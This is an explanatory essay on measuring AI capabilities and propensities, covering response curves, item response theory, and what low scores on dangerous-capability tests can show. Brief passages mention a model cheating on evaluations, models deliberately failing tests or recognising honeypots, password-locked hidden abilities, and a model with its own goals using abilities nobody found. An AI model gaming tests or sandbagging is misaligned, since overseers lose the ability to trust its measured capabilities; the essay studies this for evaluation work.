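Every task should have several phrasings by different writers. *Position* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually phrase each question only one way, and the same few people often write the questions, so the quirks of their style don't cancel out.

With 8 models, 100 tasks of each kind and 5 attempts per context, the experiment needs 480,000 runs, about 1.4 times as many as Meincke and colleagues made. It is therefore feasible for short tasks.

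For each model and each kind of task, a simple statistical model would treat the log-odds of picking the tool on task i in context c as

aᵢ + u_c

where aᵢ is the starting point for the task and u_c is the shift that the context causes. After removing the part due to chance, the researcher calculates how widely the shifts vary, as a standard deviation σ, and compares the two kinds of task:

R = σ(choice) / σ(ability)

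An R of 2 means that a typical change of context shifts the model's choices twice as much as its ability. If the shifts roughly follow a bell curve, R for a single model would have to exceed about 1.6 with 20 contexts in a group, or 2.2 with eight, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The three positions on the capability-robustness assumption predict different results.

| Position | R for harmless changes | R for pressure | R for help |
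|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities really are more robust | Well above 1 | Well above 1 | No clear prediction |
| The contrast comes from how evaluators summarise results | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Each responds to its own conditions | About 1 | Above 1 | Below 1 |

The experiment could also test the second position directly. If that position is right, a contrast between ability and choice should appear when the researcher reports ability in its best context and choice averaged across contexts, and disappear when the researcher reports both the same way.

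An R above 1 for pressure alone would not distinguish the first position from the third, so the harmless changes are the most informative group. They are also the hardest to measure, because the shifts may be small in both versions. If σ(ability) is close to zero, R becomes very large or very uncertain, so the researcher should report the two standard deviations separately.

The results would apply only to short tasks, because long agent tasks cost too much to repeat in 60 contexts. A smaller study of long tasks could use Starace's design of three scaffolds and three attempts per question, add a rule to each question, and record whether the model found the answer and whether it followed the rule.

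## Should capabilities and propensities be measured as curves instead of single numbers?

Averages and maxima both reduce a model's behaviour to one number. Some researchers prefer to vary one feature of the task or situation and report a curve showing how the behaviour changes. If they are right, a model's score can change while its capability stays the same, because scores should fall when questions get harder.

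### Fragile glasses

Voudouris and colleagues take the idea of a disposition from philosophy, where the standard example is fragility. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if someone hit it hard enough. An engineer could measure its fragility by hitting identical glasses with increasing force and recording how many break at each level. The share of a restaurant's glasses that broke last year would be a poor measure because it also depends on how carefully the staff handled them.

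AI capabilities and propensities have the same structure on this account. The quantity to measure is

p(v | π, θ)

where v is a behaviour, π stands for features of the context, and θ stands for properties of the system. A tester keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how often v occurs.

Capabilities and propensities differ in which features change the probability of a behaviour. For capabilities, these features are demands, which make the behaviour harder to carry out. In arithmetic, demands might include the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. For propensities, the features are incentives, which make a system more or less inclined to attempt the behaviour. For giving forbidden advice, incentives might include how urgent the user's need seems, whether the user offers a moral justification, and whether anyone appears to be monitoring the conversation.

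Testers must define these features before they see any results. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because they would call a question hard when models fail it and then use its difficulty to explain the failures. Testers can also easily pick the wrong behaviour to measure. Voudouris and colleagues introduce their propensity example as a test of honesty under pressure, but they propose to record whether a model gives forbidden instructions, and a perfectly honest model might give them.

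*PropensityBench* comes fairly close to this design because it increases pressure in steps, but its headline rate, unlike a curve, does not show how much pressure it took to change a model's behaviour.

### The standard curve for a capability

Psychologists have long used such curves to score exams, in a set of methods known as item response theory. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly as

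1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a test-taker's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The table shows the chances of success for a model with an ability of 2, and its expected scores on two invented tests of 100 questions.

| Difficulty | Chance of success | Questions in test A | Questions in test B |
|---|---|---|---|
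| 0 | 0.88 | 70 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 10 | 70 |
| Expected score | | 73% | 27% |

The model's score differs by 46 points between the tests, although its ability is 2 in both. An evaluator who knew the difficulties could calculate that ability from either score. Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to measuring the temperature of tea with eight makeshift indicators, such as whether a piece of chocolate melts, and reporting that five of the eight responded. Hotter tea would raise the score, but so would more sensitive indicators.

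The claim that ability is stable can still turn out to be false. If tests A and B gave clearly different estimates of ability, either the difficulty values would be wrong or the tests would be measuring different skills.

The curve also helps explain why prompts affect scores most on tasks that a model can only partly do. Ability minus difficulty equals the log-odds of success, so a clumsy prompt that lowers the log-odds by 0.5 on every question reduces this model's score by about 12 percentage points at difficulty 2, but only 6 at difficulty 0 and 4 at difficulty 4.

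### Where the difficulties come from

Many AI studies estimate the abilities of systems and the difficulty of questions together, from a table of which systems solved which questions. Voudouris and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why a question is hard. Two questions can have the same estimated difficulty even though one needs obscure knowledge and the other needs a long calculation. The estimates also depend on which systems took the test, so adding stronger models can change the estimates for the others.

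This last criticism is a little too strong for the Rasch model. If the formula fitted perfectly, adding AI models would move the scale's zero point but leave the gap between any two models unchanged. Real results never fit perfectly, however, and AI evaluators often have only a few dozen closely related models, so the gaps can change too.

The alternative is to rate difficulty from the question alone. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses a language model to rate each question on 18 kinds of demand, following written rubrics. The paper then estimates a tested model's ability on each scale from how its success rate changes as the demand rises. These estimates do not depend on which other systems took the test. The paper also uses the demand ratings to predict whether a model will succeed on new questions, including questions from unfamiliar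 benchmarks.

Curves also let evaluators estimate behaviour that they cannot safely test. Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring how a model performs as harmless tasks become more demanding, then extending the curve to dangerous tasks with the same demands, much as engineers infer a material's strength without destroying it. The method works only if both sets of tasks share the same demands, and Voudouris and colleagues call finding such demands the main scientific challenge.

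### A curve with two sides

A capability curve never falls, because more ability never makes a model less likely to answer correctly. Propensities, however, often have a best level in the middle. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model would choose badly by taking the 1% chance, and an overcautious one by taking the certain $10.

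They therefore multiply two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). In this formula, θ is the model's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the ideal band, the range of propensities that usually lead to the right choice on a given question. The number a sets how steeply the curve falls at the edges, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the edges steeper when the band is narrow, so that the chance of success stays near one half at each limit. For a band from −2 to 2, with their default steepness, the chance is 100% at a propensity of 0, 90% at 1, 54% at 2 and 17% at 3. If the upper limit moves to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the formula becomes the usual one for capabilities.

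The width of the band depends on the incentives. Suppose a model prefers red things and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will make it choose wrongly. Raising the amount in the blue pot and recording when the model switches would trace the kind of response curve Voudouris and colleagues want.

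Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each propensity and kept them easy so that lack of ability would rarely cause a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 rated the ideal band for each question on a scale from −3 to 3. Twelve models answered the questions without a system prompt and with seven system prompts that ranged from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other.

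The estimated propensity usually followed the prompt closely. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the bias the prompt asked for and the measured bias was at least 0.9. Eight of the eleven exceptions involved introversion, where one model, Nemo, had a correlation of only 0.12. Models also differed when no prompt asked for a bias. Llama 3.2, for example, scored −2.79 on risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale.

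A propensity can have a well-defined curve and still be unstable. Changing the system prompt moved θ, in many cases from one end of the scale to the other. An evaluator could say that one model's propensity changed, or that each combination of model and prompt is a separate system with its own propensity. Voudouris and colleagues accept either choice as long as the evaluator states it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did not try to shift abilities with equally direct instructions, so their results do not show that propensities are easier to shift than abilities.

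### Do propensities improve predictions?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They trained one statistical predictor on the 18 demand ratings from *General Scales*, and another on those ratings plus ratings of the propensities each question calls for. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

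One test used 360 questions about short passages. Half of the questions could not be answered from the passage, so a model that always gave an answer would often be wrong. The extra ratings raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69. A broader test used six existing benchmarks, including civil service and law school admission exams, none of which was designed to measure propensities. When the predictor was trained on questions from all six, the extra ratings raised AUROC by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When it was trained on five and had to predict results on the sixth, they raised it by 0.019, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models.

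The gain on unfamiliar benchmarks is probably real (p = 0.0068) but small, about two more correct rankings in every 100 pairs of questions. The extra ratings describe the questions, not the models. They show that questions differ in ways the 18 demands miss, but the missing features aren't necessarily incentives. A rating of how strongly a question tempts a model to answer without knowing may partly pick out questions that are hard for other reasons.

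*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released in October 2026, extends the method to 28 propensities in five groups: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. It includes rubrics and 8,376 questions that GPT-4o wrote. As a check, GPT-5.1 rated each question's ideal band without seeing the band GPT-4o had aimed for. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both limits differed by at most one level for 83.2%. One level is a loose tolerance on a seven-level scale, and agreement between two language models does not show that either is right.

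Researchers have not yet used the battery to measure any model's propensities. Every question's intended band runs to one end of the scale, so no single question is designed to detect both too much and too little of a propensity. Questions of both kinds can together locate a model on the scale, but they do not directly test the hill shape that distinguishes the new curve from the old one. The evidence for the approach also comes from a small group of researchers. José Hernández-Orallo, for example, is an author of the battery and of the papers by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues and by Voudouris and colleagues.

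### What it means for a model to try

A capability curve is misleading if the model failed because it refused or did something else, rather than because the task was too hard. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, deal with this by defining a model as capable of a task if there is some set of background conditions, such as a prompt format or sampling method, in which it would reliably succeed if it tried.

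The definition borrows from a long philosophical debate about human abilities. A pianist who refuses to play still has the ability to play, because she would succeed if she tried. It is less clear what trying means for a language model. Harding and Sharadin do not assume that models have intentions. On their definition, a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They propose a behavioural test with two conditions:

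- The output changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task.
- The output stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that does not matter.

Suppose a user tells a model to reply "57" to whatever comes next, then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but the model is not adding, because it would also reply "57" to 24 + 34. If the user had instead told the model to reply with a random number between 50 and 60, it might still have replied "57" by luck, but it would probably have given a different number if the sum had been worded differently.

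Evaluators would then discard outputs that fail the test and calculate the success rate from the rest. Refusals would not lower a model's measured ability, and successful cheating would not raise it, since a model that cheats is trying to pass the evaluation by some other route. METR followed similar logic when it left out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, and the very wide range of the resulting estimate shows how much precision can be lost by discarding informative results. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

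The behavioural test has a more serious problem with tasks at the edge of a model's ability. A model may answer two phrasings of a question differently because it is unsure, and the test would count this as not trying. Suppose a model always gets 40 of 100 questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to 10. On the other 50, it is right half the time and its answer changes with the wording. Its score is 65%, but it rises to 80% if evaluators discard the unstable answers.

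The test also builds some robustness into the definition of capability. If a change of punctuation counts as irrelevant, answers that flip with the punctuation do not count as attempts, so the remaining answers will look stable. Evaluators can avoid this by treating punctuation as a background condition and choosing the best one, but then they are measuring a maximum again. Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one way to apply their definition, and accept that it can be hard to tell which changes are relevant. They think evaluators may sometimes have to examine a model's internal workings to learn what it was doing.

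### A separator is neither a demand nor an incentive

Su and colleagues substantially shifted models' exam scores by changing only the character between solved examples in the prompt. Replacing a comma with a hash sign doesn't make a history question harder or give the model an incentive to answer differently. If capabilities vary with demands and propensities with incentives, it is unclear how to classify this variation.

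Voudouris and colleagues call prompt phrasing and answer format confounds, which change the measured performance without reflecting the capability. That suggests holding them constant, as a careful experimenter would. But the evaluator still has to choose a format, and the choice affects the estimate. The curve can include the format as a shift:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty + shift

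If a format has a shift of −1, a model with an ability of 2 will succeed 73%, 27% and 5% of the time at difficulties 0, 2 and 4. A model with an ability of 1 and no shift would have the same results, so an evaluator who used only that format could not tell the two models apart.

A format that shifted every model equally would matter little for comparing models, but the example orders that Lu and colleagues tried suited some models and not others. The shift can also differ between questions. When Parupudi reordered the answer options, gemma4-31b's total score hardly changed, but it got different questions right. Shifting the whole curve can't describe that, because some questions became easier for the model while others became harder.

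A defender could reply that incidental features are themselves demands. The model has to work out where one example ends, and a bad separator makes that harder, which would explain why Llama-3.1-70B did much better when Su and colleagues named the separator in the prompt. This is convincing for that case, but other features look more like incentives, such as the colons that seemed to push a model towards particular wrong answers in the tests by Sclar and colleagues. Evaluators could classify these features as demands or incentives only after seeing the results, and Voudouris and colleagues want to avoid that circularity.

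The account therefore seems to need at least a third kind of feature, and Voudouris and colleagues allow for more. They write that there may be sensible ways to divide up the context other than by demands and incentives, and list input type, time for deliberation, prompt ambiguity, tool access and uncertainty in the environment as candidates. Each might define its own kind of disposition. Token budgets would fit under time and scaffolds under tools, and AISI already varies the budget when it plots success against compute.

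This makes the account more realistic but weakens its implications for robustness. The original division suggests that incentives shouldn't change capabilities and demands shouldn't change propensities. It doesn't predict whether either should stay the same when the separator, budget or tools change, and some features are both incentives and demands. For example, a tight deadline gives an agent a reason to cut corners and also leaves it less time to do the work.

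Results measured as a curve can still depend on context. A time horizon comes from a curve of success against task length, which is the demand, but AISI's estimates still rose steeply with a larger token budget. An evaluator who reports a time horizon therefore has to state the token budget it assumes.

### Which features matter

There is no settled theory of which features of a context affect a model's behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues admit that researchers do not yet know what makes a mathematics problem hard for a language model or which cues most strongly bring out deception. They see filling these gaps as the main task for the field, and point out that early work on thermometers made progress even though its theory of heat was wrong.

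Makers of early thermometers could check their instruments against fixed points such as boiling water, but AI evaluators have no question that is known to have a difficulty of exactly 2 for every model. They can still check a proposed feature by using it to predict results on new tasks, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did, and dropping it if it does not improve the predictions.

Curves are already practical where a feature has natural units, such as the number of steps in a sum, the hours a task takes a person, the tokens in a budget or the money in a pot. Moral pressure and prompt ambiguity have no such units, so evaluators have to rate them with rubrics, and the curve is only as reliable as the ratings.

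## What does a low score show about what a model cannot do?

A response curve covers only the measured conditions. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know that the model won't show a dangerous ability under other conditions, and the main evidence for this is often a low score.

### Why failures prove less than successes

A model can do a task if s(m, t, c) is high in at least one reasonable context c, and cannot do it if s(m, t, c) is low in every reasonable context. One high score in a reasonable context therefore shows that a model can do a task, but even many low scores don't show that it can't, because it might score high in a reasonable context that nobody tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

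A success is evidence of a capability only if it did not come from cheating, a faulty test or a scaffold that contains the answer. Even then, one success in 20 attempts shows that the model can sometimes do the task, but not that it can do so reliably, because that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 0.3%.

A failure is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, and it is stronger evidence when the test was more likely to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can write a working exploit. If the test would reveal this ability nine times out of ten, a failure lowers the probability to 9%. If the test would reveal it only three times out of ten, a failure lowers the probability to 41%. Testers can estimate the detection rate by training models to hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password, then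 checking how often their usual methods bring it out without the password. The estimate may be too high, because a deliberately hidden ability could be easier to recover than one that needs a technique nobody has thought of.

Propensity tests have the same asymmetry. Barnett and Thiergart discuss honeypots, in which testers give a model an apparent chance to do harm unnoticed. A honeypot can expose bad behaviour, but a model that passes may have recognised the test.

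### What sixty failures rule out

Suppose testers draw 60 contexts at random from all those in which people might use a model, make one attempt in each, and never succeed. If the model's average success rate across that population is p, the chance of 60 failures is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

This probability is below 5% whenever p is above 4.9%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the average rate is at most about 5%. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of contexts gives nearly the same upper limit as the exact calculation.

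The bound applies to the average success rate across contexts, but an attacker wants the context that works best. If one context in 100 contains a technique that always works and the rest always fail, the average rate is 1%, and a random sample of 60 contexts would miss the technique 55% of the time. It would miss rarer techniques even more often.

| Contexts tried, all failures | Highest plausible average rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a technique found in 1 context in 1,000 |
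|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 94% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Sixty attempts in a few contexts give much weaker evidence of what a model cannot do than one attempt in each of 60 contexts. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts in each of six randomly chosen contexts. A model that always succeeds in 39% of contexts and never in the others would still produce this result 5% of the time.

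In practice, testers pick a handful of contexts they expect to work rather than sampling at random. If they choose well, the model's failures are stronger evidence than the formula implies. But the formula doesn't cover contexts outside the population they drew from. Even a very large sample of the prompts people were using in 2020 would have been unlikely to include step-by-step prompting.

### How testers argue for a ceiling anyway

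Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can test it in every context, so testers try to show that they searched harder for the capability than any plausible user would.

Part of this work is deciding which failures reflect a real limit of the model. A run may fail because the scaffold cut off the instructions, because the model refused, or because it submitted an answer without checking it. Other people could easily fix such problems, so a careful tester fixes them and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. A wrong step in a difficult technical argument has no obvious fix. The tester tries to improve the model's performance on a set of practice tasks, and treats whatever still goes wrong on new tasks as a real failure. Some failures are harder to classify because the same fix can help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an instruction to check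 every step may prevent errors on short problems but make the model run out of tokens on long ones.

Testers can also use forms of access that users lack. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests may include fine-tuning, because attackers could fine-tune the released model.

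Fine-tuning a model on a task can make a low score stronger evidence that the model cannot do it. If the model still fails after training on many solved examples of similar tasks, the failure is less likely to come from a poor prompt or the model's unwillingness. A success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the skill. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the method depends on having examples. Testers can train a model on known software flaws, but not on kinds of attack that nobody has discovered.

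These advantages disappear if attackers get the same access. When a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, attackers can remove the refusals and fine-tune the model. An argument that relies on the testers' special access therefore also depends on the developer keeping the weights private and secure.

### Margins for later improvements

Even a thorough search covers only the techniques that exist at the time. A developer can allow for later ones by adding a margin to the measured score, but has to decide how big the margin should be. Barnett and Thiergart cite research in which methods added after training made models perform as well as much larger ones.

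Past gains give a rough idea of how much a low score could rise. The table starts from 4.9%, the highest plausible average success rate after 60 failures and no successes, and raises its log-odds by as much as three earlier improvements raised those of other models' scores.

| Earlier improvement | Shift in log-odds | 4.9% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA Level 2 (56% to 84%) | 1.4 | 17% |
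| Step-by-step prompt for text-davinci-002 on word problems (17.7% to 78.7%) | 2.8 | 46% |
| Naptime for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflow, one attempt (0.05 to 0.71) | 3.8 | 70% |

These are among the largest gains on record, so a margin based on typical gains would be smaller. The calculation also assumes that the model can already do part of the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime on the buffer overflow tests, so a margin taken from GPT-4 Turbo would have been far too large for it.

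Some developers leave a safety margin by testing for precursors, which are easier skills that they expect a model to acquire before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the skills may be smaller than expected, so that a model acquires the dangerous one between two rounds of testing. A single improvement, such as a new elicitation method, may also give the model both skills at once.

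Repeating the tests shortens the period that a margin has to cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI's framework sets no fixed interval, but the company says it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests as needed. It also reapplies the framework when it makes a major change to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning.

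### What developers claimed in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes any one-time attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", but its decision procedure is less cautious. OpenAI sets a warning level for each automated test in advance. If a model stays below these levels, an internal group of company leaders may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action, or may ask for deeper research, including outside tests. OpenAI says it accounts for the uncertainty about elicitation, but the framework's section on evaluation gives no figure for the allowance. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

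OpenAI applied it to three new models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). The company treated all three as High, the lower of two danger levels, for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and concluded that none reached Critical, the higher level, in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but in testing they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help.

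OpenAI defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. The conclusion that GPT-5.6 is not Critical is therefore a claim about what it cannot do, based on its failures. The conclusion may well be right, since complete attacks on such targets are very hard. But Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so its failures in one set-up are not strong evidence that it would fail in others.

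Treating a model as High requires less proof, because a developer can adopt safeguards without showing that the model has the ability. OpenAI also acted on uncertain evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that preliminary evidence suggested Astra might be Critical, and that this had made the company's work on safeguards more urgent.

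Anthropic defines some of its thresholds by who would use the model and with what resources. One concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns help with novel weapons for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model meets the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it thinks the field is changing too fast.

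### The sceptics' case

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think no amount of extra testing with current methods would establish the upper limit of what a model can do, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen its best performance. A model that fails at a complete task may also be partly competent at several parts of it, and might learn the missing parts from material that a user puts in the prompt.

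They accept that testers could in principle bound the risk of misuse, but only if the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers can probably outdo amateurs. It is hard to know whether they can outdo a government, because governments keep their abilities secret. A government might also invest heavily in eliciting a model's capabilities if the model made attacks much cheaper, even if it was worse than the government's own experts.

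Barnett and Thiergart are most worried about a model that pursues its own goals. Testers who assess misuse need to consider only what people can get a model to do, but a model with its own goals might use abilities that no person had found, and might deliberately fail the tests.

Another argument is that users will always outnumber testers, so they are more likely to come across a rare context that makes a dangerous task possible. Most users aren't looking for dangerous abilities, and some who came across one would not notice. But once one person publishes a technique, every attacker can use it. So far, this concern is mostly theoretical.

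### Is a limited bound enough?

A developer only needs to know whether a particular kind of attacker, with a particular budget and over a particular period, has a small enough chance of getting a dangerous result from a model. The claim that this chance is small enough is weaker than the claim that nobody could ever succeed, and testers can sometimes support it with numbers.

Suppose a model fails in all 60 contexts that testers sample, and an attacker then makes 20 attempts in contexts drawn from the same population. If the model's average success rate is at the 95% upper confidence limit of 4.9%, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is at most 1%, testers would need about 6,000 contexts without a success, or roughly 300 for each attempt the attacker can make.

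Doing 6,000 runs of a short hacking exercise is affordable. It would cost about $60,000 at about $10 a run, the average cost of AISI's longest runs. A sample that large is not feasible for tests that involve people, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which had only 153 participants.

The calculation assumes that the attacker is no more skilled than the testers at choosing contexts. Giving the testers unrestricted access to the model and expert help makes this more plausible when the attacker is a lone criminal, but may not be enough when the attacker is a government. The result also holds only until someone publishes a better technique. The sceptics are therefore right that a low score cannot establish an unconditional ceiling, but their argument does not rule out a bound on what a weaker attacker could do in the next few months while the weights are secure. Such a bound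 is of little help when a model acts on its own, because the model is then the attacker and the relevant skill and budget are its own.

To use such a bound, a developer also has to say how large a chance it would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published safety frameworks of twelve companies and found that none stated how much risk the company would tolerate in terms of both the severity of a harm and its probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

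### How an outside review scored the commitments

Stelling and colleagues published their review in December 2025. Most of them are from SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Several criteria concern whether a company would be justified in trusting a model's low score.

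| What the framework should contain | Highest scores | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to think elicitation matches what attackers could do | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies scored 0% |
| A schedule for repeating tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven scored 10% or less |
| An allowance for improvements after training | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven scored 10% or less |
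| Outside experts who check the test methods | None above 25% | |
| Outside experts who repeat the tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | |

The best companies were much better at promising thorough tests than at allowing for later improvements. Microsoft earned its 50% by committing to repeat its evaluations at least every six months to account for new fine-tuning methods and tools. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as the falling cost of elicitation. Most also defined their danger thresholds with vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift", so it would be hard to tell how far below the threshold a low score was.

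The scores rate only what companies wrote. A company with a vague document may still test thoroughly, and one with a good document may not follow it. The scoring also involves judgement. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its scores describe an older version.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund examine the version of the policy that took effect in February 2026 but do not score it. They welcome the regular risk reports but note that Anthropic still largely judges itself. The company has to seek an independent review only if a model crosses its threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information, although a trust that oversees the company can also ask for one.

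Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old one gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause in development. A company in that position has a reason to accept a failed test as proof of inability and stop looking for a better prompt. Outside testers who are free to publish their results would partly solve this problem, but all twelve companies in the review by Stelling and colleagues scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outside findings.

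### What a test report should state

If capability scores depend on context, "the model scored 0%" is an incomplete result. A more useful report would include what the testers tried, whose abilities they were trying to match, and how long the result should be considered valid. The example in the table is invented.

| Item | Example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, without refusals | A later version may behave differently |
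| Contexts | 60, drawn from a published list of prompts and scaffolds | Shows what the failures cover |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per run, about $10 | A larger budget may succeed |
| Result | No successes, so an average rate of 0% to 5% | Separates a score from its uncertainty |
| Allowance for better methods | Up to 17%, if a new scaffold helps as much as one helped Claude Opus 4.7 | Makes the margin open to challenge |
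| Attacker | One skilled person making up to 20 attempts | Shows who the result does not cover |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if conditions change | Prevents readers from relying on an old result |

The range matters most when comparing a score with a danger threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a score of 0% and a range of 0% to 5% both look safe. Adding the allowance for better methods raises the upper end above the threshold, so the developer would have to run more tests or adopt safeguards.

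A low score's expiry date cannot depend on the calendar alone, because a new public scaffold or a fall in prices can make the result out of date within weeks. If the price of tokens halves, an attacker with $50 can afford runs twice as long, and AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised success by about the same number of points. The result would also stop being valid if users were allowed to fine-tune the model, because the original tests did not cover fine-tuned versions.

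Developers can respond to an outdated low score only while they control the model. If a new test finds a dangerous ability in a model that runs on a company's own servers, the company can restrict access or add a filter. Once the weights are public, it can still retest the model but cannot recall it. Testers of an open-weight model therefore have to choose, before release, a safety margin that covers every improvement people might make to the model for as long as they keep using it.
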